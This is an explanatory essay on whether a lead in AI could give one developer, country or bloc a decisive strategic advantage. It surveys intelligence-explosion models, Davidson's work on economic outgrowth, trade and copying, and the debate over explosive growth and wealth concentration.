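An AI developer with an unreleased model six months ahead of its rivals would have a very valuable product, and some writers think such a lead could be worth much more. Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A leader could have this advantage without using it. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union.

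### The dispute over a sudden lead

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of advanced AI, debated the question online with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, so a single project might go from ordinary to overwhelming in weeks or even hours. He based this partly on the human brain, which has much the same design as a chimpanzee's but has taken people to the Moon. If a few changes to a brain made that much difference, a few insights about AI might too.

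Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, made by thousands of people and soon spread through trade and copying. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster, and neither let one small group take over. He expected AI projects to get tools and knowledge from one another in the same way, and so to grow together. In effect, the two disagreed about whether the returns to AI research would be internal, as Yudkowsky expected, or external. The short leads and frequent overtaking among today's developers fit Hanson's view better, but developers have only recently begun to hand much of their research to AI.

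Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the speed of the change from human-level to far superhuman AI as central to the question. If the change takes days, a project a few months ahead finishes before anyone else starts. Many projects will probably go through it side by side if it takes decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that even a gradual change could produce a decisive lead, because the same lead in months covers more progress when progress is faster. He has suggested that a 20-year lead in military technology has been close to decisive over the past century. If technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the usual rate.

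### When AI does AI research

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen without any new chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. OpenAI's chips can produce roughly 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate assumes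 that AI as good as an expert researcher needs no more computing power to run than today's AI. Part of the loop already exists. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI did 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that

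dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ.

A larger β means past progress makes further progress harder, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the familiar growth law with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent ranges for two of the three include values below 1. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39. If software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

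This timetable is probably too fast even if r is right. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas most growth models assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips. Experiments need chips too, and if they have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

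Models like this one assume that enough mediocre researchers can equal one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In Tadepalli's model, AI must quickly become able to do more kinds of research task and, at the same time, get more work out of each chip. If only its efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving only its abilities spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

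An explosion requires a rate of return above 1 for each kind of improvement. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for ability and 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that allowed for the uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49 per cent of the time. It occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so the true chance may be lower.

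*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly AI progress now speeds up further AI progress. By its rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's released models gained about 16 points, and its engineers came to report that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, the reported gain would have had to be roughly tenfold, and even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

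### How a lead of six months grows

Faster progress does not by itself favour one developer. If everyone shared every discovery, the whole field would speed up. But suppose one developer fully automates its research six months before a rival does, and neither learns from the other. If both then progress at the rate Chan and colleagues estimate, the gap in their software quality widens.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's pace, compared with today | Rival's pace | Leader's software, compared with the rival's |
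|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 times as good |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.9 times |
| 17 | 10 | 2.4 | 39 times |

In the table, the rival is always six months behind. At month 17, the leader's software would be about 11 times as good as that of a rival three months behind, and about 3 times as good as that of a rival one month behind. Whether the leader dominates therefore depends on whether copying shortens the delay as progress speeds up. The table stops at month 17 because the equation reaches infinity at about month 19.

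Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also expects the widening gap to make winner-take-all outcomes more likely, but shows that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than these equations suggest. It requires the generation time, the time one AI takes to produce its successor, to fall towards zero. A fixed generation time rules out infinite growth but still allows a very large lead. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation always took three months, a developer six months ahead would be two generations ahead. If each generation were three times as good as the last, its AI would be 9 times as good as its rival's. If the two latest gains were instead 6-fold and 12-fold, its AI would be 72 times as good.

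A lead in software is also temporary. Once the leader nears the limits of what its chips can do, its progress slows, and the rival reaches the same level six months later. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI progress might speed up mainly in areas where computers can check the results, such as coding and mathematics, and be slower in messier work. To dominate for long, the leader would have to turn its lead into something lasting, such as factories, weapons or territory.

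### How one economy might outgrow the others

In a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could get a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. A country today can reinvest its output in machines, but it can't use that output to produce workers nearly as fast, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI and robots could do every job, a country could reinvest in labour as well.

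*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a simple version of the mathematics. When machines do all the work, output is

Y = A·K^β,

where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. Suppose β is 1. Doubling K then doubles output even if technology stays the same. But a country with twice as many AI workers can also do more research, which raises A, so output more than doubles. If the country reinvests a fixed fraction of it, p is above 1.

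According to the same review, growth could become extremely fast even without increasing returns. This would not help a leader, because if A never changed, output would grow at a constant percentage rate, perhaps 40 per cent a year, and countries that reinvested equally would keep their shares of world output.

Davidson's example shows how fast growth would have to become for one country to far outgrow another. Suppose one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow by 3 per cent a year, so the larger country is about 14 years ahead on the same path. If the two never trade or copy each other, it stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country, or more than 99 per cent of their combined output. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology,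 an economy might double in weeks.

### Trade and supply chains

Countries do trade, so a group of them can grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else traded freely, the rest of the world, with 75 per cent, would grow faster. With p at 2, the American share would fall to 4.5 per cent by the time the rest of the world had grown tenfold. The United States also could not easily negotiate a share above 50 per cent, because the other countries would know that it had more to lose if trade broke down.

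A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, so an eightfold rise in that ratio would give the United States about 73 per cent of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds. This comparison seems generous, because Britain's rise took four centuries and began from a tiny share, whereas an eightfold gain by the United States would have to come at the expense of rivals with modern factories and AI of their own.

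A bloc might reach half of world output more easily than a single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50 per cent. But a bare majority gives only a small advantage. With p at 2, a bloc that started with 50.5 per cent and shut out the rest would have 55 per cent after growing tenfold and 75 per cent after growing a hundredfold. These shares are based on market exchange rates, and the bloc's share is smaller after adjusting for the cost of living.

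No country makes everything it needs. An isolated United States would have to work out how to build ASML's chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade cuts output to a third everywhere, which leaves each country's share of world output unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would regain its old level in about 19 months, so it might think the sacrifice worthwhile. It might instead cut its ties gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that kept it ahead.

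The losses might not be equal, though. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and loses two thirds of it by breaking away, while the rest of the world, which still has many trading partners, loses only a third. Outputs of 60 and 40 become 20 and about 27, so the leader's share falls to 43 per cent and it produces less than the rest of the world. Before breaking away, a leader would need to be confident that its rivals depended on it at least as much as it depended on them.

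### Copying and later splits

Davidson considers copying the most serious difficulty. Followers don't have to repeat the leader's research. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, alone made similar models much easier for others to build. Customers can also copy a model through distillation, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

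AI can supply thought and planning, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI to foreign manufacturers. German manufacturers, for example, would use it to build better robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. Each sale would make both sides richer but reduce America's future share of the world economy, and no single company would have a reason to care about that reduction. The US government could ban these sales, but companies would lose a great deal of money.

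A country that wanted to outgrow the others would have to stop these sales and accept being poorer for a time. Davidson doubts that the United States would do so in normal circumstances, because it would mean shutting out friendly democracies as well as rivals. He thinks it more likely if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the economy, or if an American-led bloc extended its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. China could lead a similar bloc.

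Members of a bloc might also worry that some of them would later turn on the rest. Suppose 100 people each control 1 per cent of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, or that they might take the risk anyway. The problem is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop part of its economy from breaking away, although the history of empires suggests that this isn't always possible.

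Davidson concludes that the leading country or bloc probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it produced more than half of world output, was willing to give up some short-term growth, and made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone would manage that. His argument also depends on growth accelerating much more than most economists expect.

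### Resources in space

A country could also gain by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If energy were the only limit, a country that captured all of the sun's energy could produce about a billion times as much as the world does today.

It is less clear that expansion into space would favour the largest country. One with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the resources, leaving its share unchanged. To gain share, it would need some advantage from arriving first or a way to keep others out. Davidson argues that even without either, expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives a country 90 per cent of world output. Its technological lead disappears when technology reaches its limits and the others catch up, but if it has claimed 90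 per cent of the solar system by then, it still has more resources and stays ahead.

### Whether a single company could do it

A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Davidson suggests it could be the first to automate its research, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, win favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. That would give it nearly all the world's best mental labour, but it would also need factories, power stations and robots.

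Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its machines can double their own number every month, nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has. The initial $1 trillion is more than the US government spends on physical capital in a year.

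Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrives. At that speed, $1 trillion becomes only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and reaching $400 trillion takes more than eight years. The example also assumes that nobody else's capital grows much. If the rest of the world doubled its capital every year, it would have about $673 trillion after nine months, and a company that doubled its capital every month would still have less.

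After publishing the essay, Davidson decided that he had begun his analysis at too early a point. A rival that catches up in software can match the company's AI, so the outcome depends on how fast the company's machines can multiply by the time software progress slows down. By then the company would have far better AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots. He now considers success more plausible, though he would still bet against it. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, but it would need its own government to let it become that powerful.

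### Whether secrets would still leak

Kokotajlo thinks that Davidson overestimates how much copying would help others keep up with the leader. When thousands of engineers know how something works, the knowledge spreads as some change jobs and others talk. If AI does the research inside a data centre, very few people may know anything worth leaking, and spies will have nobody to recruit. People also copy at human speed. If engineers need a year to learn to copy a new machine by taking it apart, and the leader makes 100 years' worth of progress in that year, their copy will be that far behind the leader's latest machines.

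Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying too, since working from an existing product is easier than inventing one. He also thought most ideas spread through products and publications rather than spying. Much of their disagreement is about how good the followers' AI would be. Other countries can copy quickly if they can rent AI nearly as good as the leader's, but not if the leader keeps its best AI to itself for six months. However, a company that keeps its best model private gives up sales revenue it may need to pay for chips.

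Even complete economic dominance might not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia has nuclear weapons and the United States cannot dictate to it. Davidson replies that a country with such a large lead would eventually develop technology that could destroy or block those weapons. That seems possible, but other nuclear states might anticipate this and act while their weapons still worked.

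### Doubts that growth would accelerate

All of this assumes that AI would accelerate economic growth, which many economists doubt. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) examines whether world output will grow by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average for the rest of the century. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

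The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated the chance of explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, for at least ten years. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65 per cent if AI can do nearly all human work, and Clancy at 10 to 20 per cent.

Clancy's main reason for doubting that growth will explode is that invention involves many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines take over half the tasks and the people who did them move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers and takes half as long. But if machines take over 1 per cent of tasks a year while each task becomes 1 per cent harder, the two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 per cent, much as it did throughout the twentieth century. Growth would explode only if automation went much faster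 or took over every task.

Besiroglu expects AI to automate work much faster than earlier machines did. Those machines each replaced a small part of production, whereas AI as capable as a person could take over many tasks at once. He estimates that even if a quarter of tasks still needed people, ten times as many digital workers would help about as much as doubling the number of people. Clancy points out that companies have always had good reasons to automate whatever is holding them back, yet growth did not accelerate.

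New technology also tends to spread slowly, but Cunningham argues in *Taking AGI Literally* that this would not matter for long. Suppose AI lets potential output double every year, while actual output closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between the two each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5 per cent of the gap adds more in one year than the entire original output.

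Cunningham replies that if there are still tasks only people can do, AGI has not arrived. This suggests that some of the disagreement, though not all of it, is about when AI will be able to do everything rather than what would happen then. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected that AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 would bring only about 1.5 per cent of extra GDP growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with a scenario of slow AI progress.

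### Concentration through saving

Wealth could become concentrated even if size brought no advantage. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 10 per cent a year on them. One reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other 50 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 9 and 5 per cent a year. Neither rate rises as the family gets richer, but after 59 years the thriftier family has 90 per cent of their combined wealth. If AI raised the return to 100 per cent a year, reaching that share would take about nine years.

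Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that after full automation, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors could end up owning nearly everything. As long as machines need workers, building more machines makes workers scarcer, which raises wages and lowers the return on further machines. If machines can do all the work, this no longer happens, and people without capital have no wages to save.

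Scale might still add to the effect. According to Trammell and Patel, the economist Thomas Piketty thought the rich pull ahead partly because they save more, but mainly because economies of scale in managing wealth give large fortunes higher returns. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) points out that such scenarios combine many separate assumptions, including how fast equipment wears out, how much investors' returns differ and who really pays a tax on capital. A family's patience also may not last the 59 years in the example, which cover about two generations, and one extravagant heir could undo much of the gain.

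Countries also save at different rates. Suppose machines return 50 per cent a year, and one country reinvests 60 per cent of its income while another, four times as large, reinvests 30 per cent. The smaller country catches up in about 11 years. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI. An autocracy can more easily limit what its people consume, although it might waste the savings on weapons or palaces.

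### Whether poorer countries would still catch up

Trammell also discussed why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Several Asian countries industrialised by using cheap labour to make goods for export, and learned better methods as they went. Cheap labour is no advantage if robots can do the work for less. Low wages also give employers less reason to automate. A robot that costs $20,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $50,000, but not one who earns $3,000.

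A country that adopted AI late would fall far behind if growth were fast. Suppose growth in the leading economies jumps from 2 to 20 per cent a year, and the same jump happens in a poorer country ten years later. During those ten years, the ratio of the leaders' output to the poorer country's grows fivefold. It then stays at that level unless the poorer country grows even faster than the leaders.

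The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies over two centuries and found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, but the gap between how much rich and poor countries use them has grown. AI could follow the same pattern. Someone in Benin can open a chatbot the day it is released, but a factory there may wait years for robots and reliable electricity. This pattern would raise the combined share of the world economy held by the countries that automated first, as in the nineteenth century, without putting any one of them in control. If the poorer country in the example cut its delay from ten years to two, the gap would widen by only about 38 per cent.
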